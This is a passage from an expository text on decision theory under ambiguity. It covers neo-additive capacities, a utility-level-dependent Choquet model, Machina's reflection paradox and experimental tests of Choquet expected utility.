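Each model then becomes a condition on θ. C-independence holds exactly when mixing an act with a constant leaves its θ unchanged. For comonotonic independence, let r(f) be the gap between the highest and lowest utilities of f. The axiom holds exactly when

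θ(m)·r(m) = λ·θ(f)·r(f) + (1−λ)·θ(g)·r(g)

for all comonotonic f and g, where m is the mixture λf + (1−λ)g. The product θ(f)·r(f) is the amount by which the value of f exceeds its lowest utility, so this is comonotonic additivity in another form. To get CEU, one adds monotonicity, which needs checking only for pairs of acts with equally good best results or equally good worst results.

For some models, Hartmann and Baccelli can replace comonotonic acts with acts that share a worst state (*co-minimal* acts) or a best state (*co-maximal* acts). Comonotonic acts share both, but two acts that share both may still rank the states in between differently. If the equation holds for all co-minimal acts, and θ(f) + θ(g) = 1 whenever the half-and-half mixture of f and g has the same utility in every state, the person maximises SEU. Their theorems for CEU in general, and for convex capacities, keep a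 condition on comonotonic acts.

They can drop that condition for *neo-additive* capacities, which Chateauneuf, Eichberger and Grant introduced in 2007. The name is short for "non-extreme outcome". These capacities have the form

v(E) = δγ + (1−δ)·π(E) for every event E other than ∅ and S,

where π is an additive probability and δ and γ lie between 0 and 1. The Choquet integral then becomes

V(f) = (1−δ)·∫ u(f) dπ + δ·[γ·max u(f) + (1−γ)·min u(f)].

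This is expected utility with extra weight on the best and worst results. Chateauneuf and his co-authors interpret π as the person's belief, δ as the ambiguity the person perceives, and γ as the person's attitude to that ambiguity, with higher values of γ meaning more optimism.

For example, let π give each of three horses probability 1/3, with δ = 0.4 and γ = ¼. A bet on one horse is then worth 0.3 and a bet on two is worth 0.5.

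- Bets on the first horse and on the second are co-minimal, because both lose if the third horse wins. Their half-and-half mixture is worth ½·0.5 = 0.25, which is less than either bet. Mixing has lowered the best result and left the worst unchanged.
- Bets on "first or second" and on "first or third" are co-maximal. Their half-and-half mixture has utility 1 if the first horse wins and ½ otherwise, so it is worth ½ + ½·0.3 = 0.65, which is more than either. Mixing has raised the worst result and left the best unchanged.

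Hartmann and Baccelli prove that, given monotonicity, preferences are neo-additive exactly when a mixture of co-minimal acts is never worth more than the average of their values and a mixture of co-maximal acts is never worth less. Comonotonic acts satisfy both inequalities, so their mixtures are worth exactly the average. For a convex capacity, a mixture of co-minimal acts is never worth less than the average.

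A few bets are enough to measure δ and γ. If E₁, E₂ and E₃ are nonempty, disjoint and cover all the states,

δ = 1 + v(E₁) + v(E₂) + v(E₃) − v(E₁∪E₂) − v(E₁∪E₃) − v(E₂∪E₃),

γ = [v(E₁) + v(E₂) − v(E₁∪E₂)] / δ, provided δ is not zero.

For the three horses, this gives δ = 1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 and γ = 0.1/0.4 = ¼.

A neo-additive capacity is too simple to explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. For events other than ∅ and S, it is a nondecreasing function of the probability π alone, so it fails for the same reason as rank-dependent expected utility. The parameter δ applies equally to every event, so it cannot represent more trust in the number of red balls than in the number of yellow ones.

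### A capacity that depends on the utility level

Invariant biseparable preferences satisfy C-independence but need not be neutral towards mixing equally good comonotonic acts. In *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (September 2026), Kemal Ozbek keeps this neutrality and drops C-independence, because experiments show people's attitudes to ambiguity changing as they become better off. He assumes finitely many states, scales utility to run from 0 to 1, and requires the preference to satisfy five axioms.

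- Continuous weak order: ≿ is complete and transitive, and for every act f, the set of acts at least as good as f and the set of acts at most as good as f are both closed.
- Monotonicity: an act with at least as high a utility in every state is at least as good.
- Strict order of constants: a higher sure utility is strictly better than a lower one.
- Comonotonic betweenness: let f and g be comonotonic, and let m be any mixture of them with positive weight on both. If f ≻ g, then f ≻ m ≻ g, and if f ∼ g, then m ∼ f.
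- Boundary interiority: every act that has utility 0 or 1 in some state, except the sure 0 and the sure 1, is as good as some sure utility strictly between 0 and 1.

With a single fixed capacity, the last axiom requires every event other than ∅ and S to have a capacity strictly between 0 and 1, so it excludes someone who judges every act by its worst result.

The axioms hold exactly when there is a capacity vₜ for each utility level t strictly between 0 and 1, and the value of each act f other than the sure 0 and the sure 1 is the number t that solves

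∫ u(f) dvₜ = t.

The capacity used to evaluate an act depends on the act's value, so the equation determines both together. The capacities must change continuously with t, and the equation must have exactly one solution for each of these acts. Only one such family represents a given preference.

All acts of equal value share one capacity, whereas in Chew and Wakker's cumulative utility an event's weight can vary across outcomes within the same act.

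### How one capacity emerges at each level

The proof first considers acts that rank the states in the same way. These acts are comonotonic, so betweenness applies to all of them. A 2025 theorem by Fernando Payró then gives, for each utility level t, a set of weights on the states such that an act with this ranking is as good as a sure t exactly when its weighted average utility is t. Betweenness and monotonicity imply that the weights are nonnegative and that an act is better than a sure t when its weighted average is above t.

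Each ranking has its own weights, and so far nothing connects the weights of different rankings. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, red comes first in both the ranking red, yellow, green and the ranking red, green, yellow. A capacity exists only if red has the same weight in both. In general, an event E must have the same total weight in any two rankings that place all its states above the rest.

To prove this, Ozbek uses an act with utility t + a on E and t − b elsewhere. Because of the ties, the act belongs to both rankings. If a ranking gives E a total weight of r, the act is at least as good as a sure t when ar ≥ b(1 − r). Suppose one ranking gave E a total weight of 0.4 and the other gave it 0.5, and let a = 0.12 and b = 0.1. The act would then be worse than a sure t under the first ranking, since 0.048 < 0.06, but better under the second, since 0.06 > 0.05, which is impossible for a single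 preference. Some choice of a and b produces such a contradiction whenever the two total weights differ, so they must be equal.

We define vₜ(E) as this common total. It never decreases when an event grows, because for any two nested events some ranking puts both at the top. The weighted average for each ranking is then the Choquet integral under vₜ. We can also measure the capacity with the same acts, since if the person is indifferent between the act and a sure t, with a and b both positive, then vₜ(E) = b/(a + b).

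### A two-state example

Suppose that for an untested coin

vₜ(heads) = vₜ(tails) = 0.3 + 0.2t.

This person becomes less cautious as the value of the act rises. For an act with utility x on heads and y on tails, where x ≥ y, the equation is y + (x − y)(0.3 + 0.2t) = t, and its solution is

t = [y + 0.3(x − y)] / [1 − 0.2(x − y)].

| Utility on heads | Utility on tails | Value t | vₜ(heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
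| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.444 |

This schedule meets a sufficient condition in *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*. The capacities of heads and tails stay strictly between 0 and 1, even in the limit at either end of the scale, and they change by less than t does. When t rises, the left side of the equation rises by at most a fifth as much, so the two sides can be equal only once. If vₜ(heads) were equal to t, every level would solve the equation for a bet with utilities 1 and 0, so the bet would have no definite value.

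The second and last rows show the person violating C-independence. The last act adds 0.5 to both utilities of the second act, but its value is 0.556 higher. The person therefore prefers a sure 0.2 to the second act but prefers the last act to a sure 0.7.

Comonotonic betweenness still holds. The act with utilities 0.5 and 0 is worth 1/6, and its half-and-half mixture with a sure 1/6 has utilities 1/3 and 1/12. The formula gives this mixture a value of 1/6 as well.

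All the capacities in the example are convex. At t = 0.167, the core contains every probability of heads from 0.333 to 0.667, while at t = 0.722 it contains only those from 0.444 to 0.556. The person acts as if they took fewer priors seriously when they are better off. But we cannot tell from the model whether they perceive less ambiguity or mind it less.

### What restores a fixed capacity

A preference that satisfies Ozbek's axioms has the same capacity at every level exactly when its values are *translation invariant*, meaning that adding a constant c to every utility adds c to the value. If the capacity is the same at every level, translation invariance follows from the properties of the Choquet integral. For the converse, let r = vₜ(E) and take a small ε > 0. An act with utility t + ε(1−r) on E and t − εr elsewhere has value t. If we add c to both utilities, translation invariance gives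 the new act value t + c. Solving the equation at level t + c shows that the capacity of E there is also r. This holds for every event and every pair of levels, so the capacity is the same at every level.

*Weak certainty independence*, an axiom weaker than C-independence, is enough to guarantee translation invariance. Suppose someone prefers a mixture of f and a constant act to a mixture of g and that constant act in the same proportions. The axiom requires only that they keep this preference when any other constant act replaces the first in both mixtures. The person with the untested coin violates even this. They prefer a sure 0.4 to a bet on heads when each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, but they prefer the bet when each is mixed half and half with a sure 1.

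Other ways of strengthening comonotonic betweenness lead to other familiar models.

| Condition on mixtures | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Comonotonic betweenness | May be non-additive and may change with t |
| Betweenness for all acts | Additive at each level, but may change with t |
| Comonotonic independence | Fixed, but may be non-additive (CEU) |
| Betweenness for all acts and comonotonic independence | Fixed and additive (SEU) |

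Because the boundary axiom still holds, the CEU preferences in the third row are those whose capacity is strictly between 0 and 1 for every event other than ∅ and S. In the last row, every state has positive probability.

Ozbek compares his model with one that Payró, Takeoka and Xia proposed in 2026, in which the person chooses a capacity for each act, picking the one that gives the highest Choquet integral minus a cognitive cost that depends on the capacity. Adding a constant to every utility raises all these integrals equally, so the person chooses the same capacity and values are translation invariant. But mixing two equally good comonotonic acts can make the person worse off, because the capacity that suits one act may not suit the other. If we require the person to be indifferent between such a mixture and the original acts, this model also reduces to CEU.

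## Tests and counterexamples

Ellsberg's bets pay one of two amounts, and for such bets CEU requires little more than a capacity that never falls when an event grows. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, used acts with three or more possible payoffs to construct choices in which plausible preferences violate CEU, as Ellsberg had done for SEU.

### Machina's reflection example

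There are four states. States 1 and 2 together are exactly as likely as states 3 and 4 together, but nobody knows how the chance divides within either pair. The acts pay these amounts in dollars:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| f₂ | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| f₃ | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| f₄ | 0 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

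If the utility of nothing is 0, a CEU maximiser values f₁ at

u(4,000)·v({1,2,3}) + [u(8,000) − u(4,000)]·v({2}).

The value of f₂ is the same as that of f₁, except that v({3}) replaces v({2}). The values of f₃ and f₄ both contain v({2,3,4}) instead of v({1,2,3}), and differ only in that f₃ has v({2}) where f₄ has v({3}). Both choices depend on whether v({2}) or v({3}) is larger, so someone who prefers f₂ to f₁ must also prefer f₄ to f₃.

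The information suggests the opposite. Reversing the row for f₁ gives f₄, and reversing the row for f₂ gives f₃. Since the person knows the same things about both halves of the table, f₁ should be as good as f₄ and f₂ as good as f₃. Someone who prefers f₂ to f₁ should then prefer f₃ to f₄. A CEU maximiser can respect the symmetry only by being indifferent in both choices.

A person might prefer f₂ to f₁ because f₂ pays $4,000 with a chance of exactly ½, while under f₁ that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. They might instead prefer f₁ because with f₂ the whole difference between $8,000 and nothing depends on one unknown division, while f₁ splits it between two. Or they might be indifferent, because both acts pay at least $4,000 in states 1, 2 and 3, and both pay $8,000 in a single state about which the person knows equally little. Under CEU, the only events that matter are those in which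 an act pays at least a given amount.

A property called *tail-separability* links the two choices. If two acts share their worst outcomes, changing those outcomes should not change how the acts rank, as long as the new outcomes are still the worst. The same holds for shared best outcomes. We get from f₁ and f₂ to f₃ and f₄ by raising the payment in state 4 from 0 to $4,000 in both acts and then lowering the payment in state 1 from $4,000 to 0. At each step, the changed outcome is among the worst in both acts.

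Machina's other example, which does not rely on symmetry, uses an urn of 101 balls. Events 1 and 2 together account for 50 balls and events 3 and 4 for the other 51, and the division within each pair is again unknown.

| Act | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ | 8,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| g₂ | 8,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| g₃ | 12,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
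| g₄ | 12,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 0 |

A cautious person might prefer g₁ to g₂, because g₁ pays $8,000 with a known chance of 50/101. The same person might prefer g₄ to g₃ because of the extra ball, since both of those acts are ambiguous. CEU rules out this combination, because both comparisons depend on whether v({1,2}) or v({1,3}) is larger.

### What people chose

L'Haridon and Placido (2008), in *Betting on Machina's reflection example*, tested the reflection example on 94 students in France. The urn held 20 balls, 10 of them red or yellow and 10 black or green. In one version, the shared outcome that moved was the worst, and the prizes were €0, €25 and €50. In the other, it was the best, and the prizes were €25, €50 and €75. Each student answered both versions twice, with the colours swapped the second time. The questionnaire did not let students express indifference.

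The table shows how many students preferred the act with a known chance of the middle prize in both choices, in only one, or in neither. Under CEU, a student who is not indifferent must prefer that act in exactly one of the two choices.

| Version | Known chance in both | Known chance in neither | Known chance in one | Share violating CEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst prize moves | 44 | 24 | 26 | 72% |
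| The same, colours swapped | 43 | 28 | 23 | 76% |
| Best prize moves | 47 | 33 | 14 | 85% |
| The same, colours swapped | 54 | 29 | 11 | 88% |

In the same experiment, 65% of the students violated SEU in Ellsberg's three-colour problem, so CEU did worse on Machina's problem than SEU did on Ellsberg's.

A forced choice is a poor test of a theory that allows indifference, but random answers from indifferent students would not alone explain these results. About half the students would then have violated CEU, and the two violating patterns would have been equally common, but neither was the case. L'Haridon and Placido repeated the experiment with 42 other students who could declare themselves indifferent. Only two did so throughout, and 69% to 83% still violated CEU, depending on the version.

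Another difficulty is that the experimenters paid only one student in each group, for one randomly chosen answer. *Randomize at your own Risk* examines the possibility that people in such experiments treat all their answers as a single decision, in which case the random draw acts as a hedge. Suppose a student answers only the two questions in Machina's table, and the three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Choosing f₂ and f₃ then amounts to an even mixture with utilities (½, 1½, 1½, ½), while choosing f₁ and f₃ gives (½, 2, 1, ½). If v({2}) = v({3}), the first mixture is worth ½·[v({2,3}) − v({2}) − v({3})] more, which is never negative for a convex capacity. So an uncertainty-averse CEU maximiser who thinks this way may have a reason to give answers that look like a violation. However, choosing f₁ and f₄ gives the same mixture as choosing f₂ and f₃, so hedging cannot explain why so many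 more students took the known chance in both questions than in neither.

L'Haridon and Placido suggest that the violations result from how people simplify the problem. A student who compares f₁ with f₂ easily sees that both pay nothing in state 4 and ignores that state. It is harder to see that both pay the middle prize in state 1, because the questionnaire grouped colours that paid the same amount. If a clearer layout removed most of the violations, the experiment would be better evidence about questionnaires than about attitudes to ambiguity. But the engineering students in the sample violated CEU more often than the others, which makes a simple failure to understand the problem a less likely explanation.

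### Uncertainty aversion fails as well

Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido (2011), in *Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes*, proved that Machina's examples also contradict four other popular models: maxmin expected utility, variational preferences (which add a prior-specific cost to expected utility before taking the minimum), α-maxmin (a fixed average of the lowest and highest expected utility), and the smooth model (which averages a transformation of expected utility over the priors). Giving up the capacity therefore does not by itself resolve the paradoxes.

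For models that satisfy uncertainty aversion, we can see why by taking utilities 0, 1 and 2 again. Then f₁ has the profile (1, 2, 1, 0), and the even mixture of f₂ and f₃ has the profile (½, 1½, 1½, ½).

1. f₁ is better than the mixture by ½ in states 1 and 2 and worse by ½ in states 3 and 4. The two pairs of states are equally likely, so every prior that respects this fact gives f₁ and the mixture the same expected utility. By Consistency, the person is indifferent between them.
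2. By symmetry, f₂ and f₃ are equally good, and uncertainty aversion then makes their mixture at least as good as f₂.
3. So f₁ is at least as good as f₂.

If the utility of $4,000 is a fraction a of the utility of $8,000, a mixture with weight a on f₂ and 1−a on f₃ gives the same result. The most common choice in the experiment, f₂ over f₁, therefore contradicts uncertainty aversion for anyone who accepts the symmetry and the known even chance.

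Maxmin can accommodate the opposite choice. Suppose every prior gives states 2 and 3 a total probability of ½, but the probability of state 3 ranges from 1/8 to 3/8 across the priors. Then f₁ is worth 1 and f₂ only ¾. However, the description of the urn doesn't fix the total probability of states 2 and 3, and if the two unknown divisions vary independently over the same range, maxmin also implies indifference.

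A person who strictly prefers f₂ can point to its known chance of the middle prize. But by this argument, they must either deny that a hedge between two equally good acts is harmless, or refuse to exchange acts that have the same expected utility under every prior they consider. Either position needs a defence, so the reflection example is a weaker objection to CEU as a standard of reasoning than to CEU as a description of choice.

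Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, defends the first position. In his *vector expected utility* (VEU), a person calculates expected utility under one baseline probability, then adjusts it for each source of ambiguity. In the reflection example, the baseline gives each state probability ¼, and the two sources are the division between states 1 and 2 and the division between states 3 and 4. An act's exposure x to a source is a quarter of the difference between its utilities in the two states. The person deducts ½·[√(1+|x|) − 1] for each source.

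Let the prizes have utilities 0, 2 and 4, so that all four acts have a baseline value of 2. f₁ has an exposure of ½ to each source, which lowers its value by a total of 0.225, while f₂ has an exposure of 1 to a single source, which lowers its value by 0.207. So f₂ is better than f₁, and by the same calculation f₃ is better than f₄. Because the square root flattens out, one large exposure reduces value less than two exposures of half the size. Siniscalchi interprets this as a wish to face as few sources of ambiguity as possible.

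The deductions are never negative, so this person is averse to ambiguity by Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, though not by Schmeidler's. The model allows the pattern but does not predict it, because the person would prefer f₁ and f₄ if the deduction grew more than proportionally with exposure, and would be indifferent if it grew in proportion.

Dillenberger and Segal (2015) replied to Machina with Segal's 1987 model. In this model, a person assigns probabilities to the possible compositions of the urn, replaces the lottery that each composition would produce with its certainty equivalent, and then evaluates the resulting lottery over certainty equivalents. Neither step uses expected utility, and the person does not multiply the probabilities from the two steps. The model can accommodate Machina's examples because it drops both CEU's treatment of lotteries and CEU's use of "at least"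 events.

### A later problem with three outcomes

Machina later proposed a problem in which many models imply indifference between two acts. An urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is black or white. The prizes are $0, $100 and an amount c that the person finds as good as a 50% chance of $100. The first act pays $100 on red, c on white and nothing on black. The second pays nothing on red, $100 on white and c on black. The ambiguity concerns the two lower prizes in the first act and the two higher prizes in the second.

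If $100 has utility 1, then c has utility ½. The first act is better by 1 on red and worse by ½ on each other colour. Since red has a chance of 1/3, these differences cancel in expectation under every composition of the urn. The acts are therefore equally good by the same reasoning as in the reflection example, but without relying on symmetry or uncertainty aversion. For a CEU maximiser who respects the known share of red balls, both acts are worth 1/3 + ½·v(white).

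Chen and Schonger (2016), in *Testing axiomatizations of ambiguity aversion*, ran three experiments on this problem and found that people were not indifferent. They also proved that independence implies indifference, which explains why so many models make the same prediction. The experimental result counts against CEU as a description, but ambiguity need not be the cause. If someone violates expected utility for known chances, the amount c they name does not have half the utility of $100, and the two acts no longer balance. Isolating the effect of ambiguity would require measuring utility by a method that allows for distorted probabilities.

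### Direct tests of comonotonic independence

Wakker and colleagues tested comonotonic independence against full independence in 1994, using known probabilities. In their experiment, 84 psychology students in North Carolina chose between pairs of gambles on a card from a deck numbered 1 to 100. One set of pairs had this form:

| Cards | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–55 | common amount | common amount |
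| 56–80 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| 81–100 | $7.00 | $9.00 |

The common amount was $0.50, $3.50, $6.50 or $9.50. Full independence requires the same choice in all four pairs. Comonotonic independence requires the same choice at $0.50 and $3.50, because the common amount is the lowest in both gambles at either value. It allows a change at $6.50, where the common amount moves to the middle, and another at $9.50, where it becomes the highest. The experiment used six such sets of four pairs, and each student answered every pair twice.

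If people's weights depend on the ranking of outcomes, they should change their choice more often when the ranking changes. Wakker and colleagues expected this pattern but found it only in pairs of gambles modelled on Maurice Allais's 1953 paradox, in which one of the gambles can be a sure gain. For the other pairs, comonotonic independence described the choices no better than full independence did.

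In Schmeidler's version of CEU, people maximize expected utility when probabilities are known, so it predicts full independence throughout the experiment. The Allais-type choices count against this prediction. The failure to find ranking effects elsewhere is consistent with it, and is more damaging to rank-dependent utility and to versions of CEU that use rank-dependent utility for known probabilities. The experiment deliberately excluded choices with unknown probabilities, so its results don't test CEU there.

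The experiment also provides evidence on weak order. When the students faced the same pair a second time, they made the same choice in only 67% of cases, where pure guessing would give 50%. A theory with one complete ranking can explain this only if people are often close to indifferent. Wakker and colleagues had chosen gambles that were close in value, since otherwise few people would switch under any theory, so the low figure doesn't show that people lack stable preferences. But with choices this inconsistent, an effect of rank would have to be fairly large to be visible.

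Mangelsdorff and Weber (1992), in *Testing choquet expected utility*, studied choices with unknown probabilities. They replicated Ellsberg's pattern, measured each participant's capacity, and used it to predict other choices. The measured capacities lacked some properties the theory requires, and CEU was not really better than expected utility at predicting choices.

CEU may predict no better than expected utility even if it is closer to the truth. One reason may be that a capacity has many more values to measure than a probability, and errors in measuring the extra values can cancel the benefit of having them. This would make CEU less useful for forecasting, but it would not show that the theory is false.

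Other evidence is mixed. L'Haridon and Placido report that only about 25% of people violated tail-separability under uncertainty in Fennema and Wakker's 1996 test, although CEU still did no better than SEU overall. They also cite Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, who measured decision weights from betting odds and found that the weights depended on rank. Hey and colleagues found support for CEU in choices about balls tumbling in a bingo blower, which people could see but not count. In *An Allais paradox for generalized Expected Utility Theories*, Placido (2008) reports that results from a modified Allais problem with known probabilities tended to support tail-separability.

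CEU seems to do best when a problem contains one source of ambiguity or a sure option, and worst when an act combines two separate sources, as in the reflection example. A capacity can express how much a person distrusts each event, but not a dislike of facing several unknown quantities at once.

None of these experiments gives a reason to return to SEU, which accounts for Ellsberg's choices less well than CEU does. They also don't weaken the main normative argument against SEU, that the choice of a single probability is often arbitrary. Gilboa and Marinacci add that economists use confidence intervals and hypothesis tests, which don't assign a probability to an unknown parameter, and that economic models should allow people to be equally aware of their own ignorance. These arguments support a theory that allows non-additive beliefs, but not the Choquet integral in particular.

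### Certainty independence and a fixed capacity

Certainty independence implies that caution does not depend on how well off a person is. We can test this without measuring utility. Suppose a person is indifferent between a bet that pays €10 on yellow and nothing otherwise, and a known chance p of €10. Under CEU, p is v(yellow). If we replace €10 and nothing with €110 and €100 in both options, the same p should make them equally good. A higher p would mean that the person has become less cautious.

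*Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* reports that Baillon and Placido (2019) rejected the hypothesis that ambiguity aversion stays constant as people become better off, and found substantial evidence that it decreases. König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann (2023) found evidence against certainty independence itself. Bouchouicha and colleagues (2017) found that attitudes to ambiguity vary with the size of the stakes. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* warns that these results may have different causes, and that some of the experiments do not separate a person's overall utility level from other influences. One response is Ozbek's model, in which the capacity depends on the overall utility level.

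These findings affect maxmin expected utility and every other invariant biseparable model as much as CEU. They also raise the question of whether people should satisfy certainty independence. The argument for the axiom is that a constant act cannot hedge anything, and the experiments do not contradict this. But mixing an act with a constant act also raises or lowers every possible result, and the argument does not explain why someone's caution should stay the same when that happens. Economists generally consider it reasonable for people to take more risks as they become richer, and it seems reasonable for them to tolerate more ambiguity too.

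Losses cause a further problem for CEU. If the untested coin has a capacity of 0.4 for each side, a gain of 1 on heads is worth 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a tested coin. A loss of 1 on heads is worth −0.6, compared with −0.5 for a tested coin. CEU therefore implies that someone who avoids the untested coin for gains also avoids it for losses. In experiments, people tend to seek ambiguity more when they face losses. Cumulative prospect theory can accommodate this because it has a separate capacity for losses.

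### Lotteries and monotonicity

Stefan Trautmann and Peter Wakker argued in 2018 that the Anscombe–Aumann setting makes CEU hard to test. The axioms in this setting assume monotonicity and expected utility for lotteries, neither of which has anything to do with ambiguity. Both assumptions may be acceptable as norms, but people violate them, so when an experiment finds a violation of CEU, the cause may be a failure of one of these assumptions.

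Someone who violates expected utility can also violate monotonicity. Many people prefer €30 for sure to an 80% chance of €45, but prefer a 20% chance of €45 to a 25% chance of €30. This violates expected utility, because the chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first. Now suppose someone with these preferences draws one of four equally likely cards, one of each suit. One act pays €30 if the card is a heart and nothing otherwise. The other gives an 80% chance of €45 if the card is a heart and nothing otherwise. The first act's result is at least as good as the second's in every state, so monotonicity requires the person to prefer the first. But the first act offers a 25% chance of €30 overall, and the second a 20% chance of €45. If the person cares only about the overall chances, they will choose the second act and violate monotonicity.

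Trautmann and Wakker's remedy replaces each lottery in an act with the sure amount that the person finds equally good. People then face only simple choices, and the experimenter can test the assumptions about ambiguity separately. In their own experiment, the assumptions still failed, because people treated gains and losses differently.

Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested the related assumption that people treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the same overall chances. Participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from each of four ten-ball urns. One urn held five red and five black balls, and another had an unknown composition. The experimenter chose the composition of the other two by a draw with known chances. In one, every number of red balls from zero to ten was equally likely, and the other was filled with a single colour chosen at random.

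Three of the urns therefore gave a known overall chance of ½. CEU in the Anscombe–Aumann setting requires a person to be indifferent between these three, however much they dislike the unknown urn. Halevy found instead that people who avoided ambiguity usually did not reduce the compound lotteries to their overall chances, while people who were indifferent to ambiguity usually did.

This casts some doubt on interpreting the capacity v as a response to missing information. If a person discounts both the unknown urn and an urn whose composition is set by a draw with known odds, missing information cannot be the whole explanation, since none is missing in the second case. The capacity may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty that resolves in stages.

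The derivations that include the roulette wheel's outcomes in the state space avoid Anscombe–Aumann mixtures, and Van Oosten and Wang's theorem also allows people to distort known probabilities. Machina's examples still apply to both, because they need only the Choquet integral and four acts that pay money.
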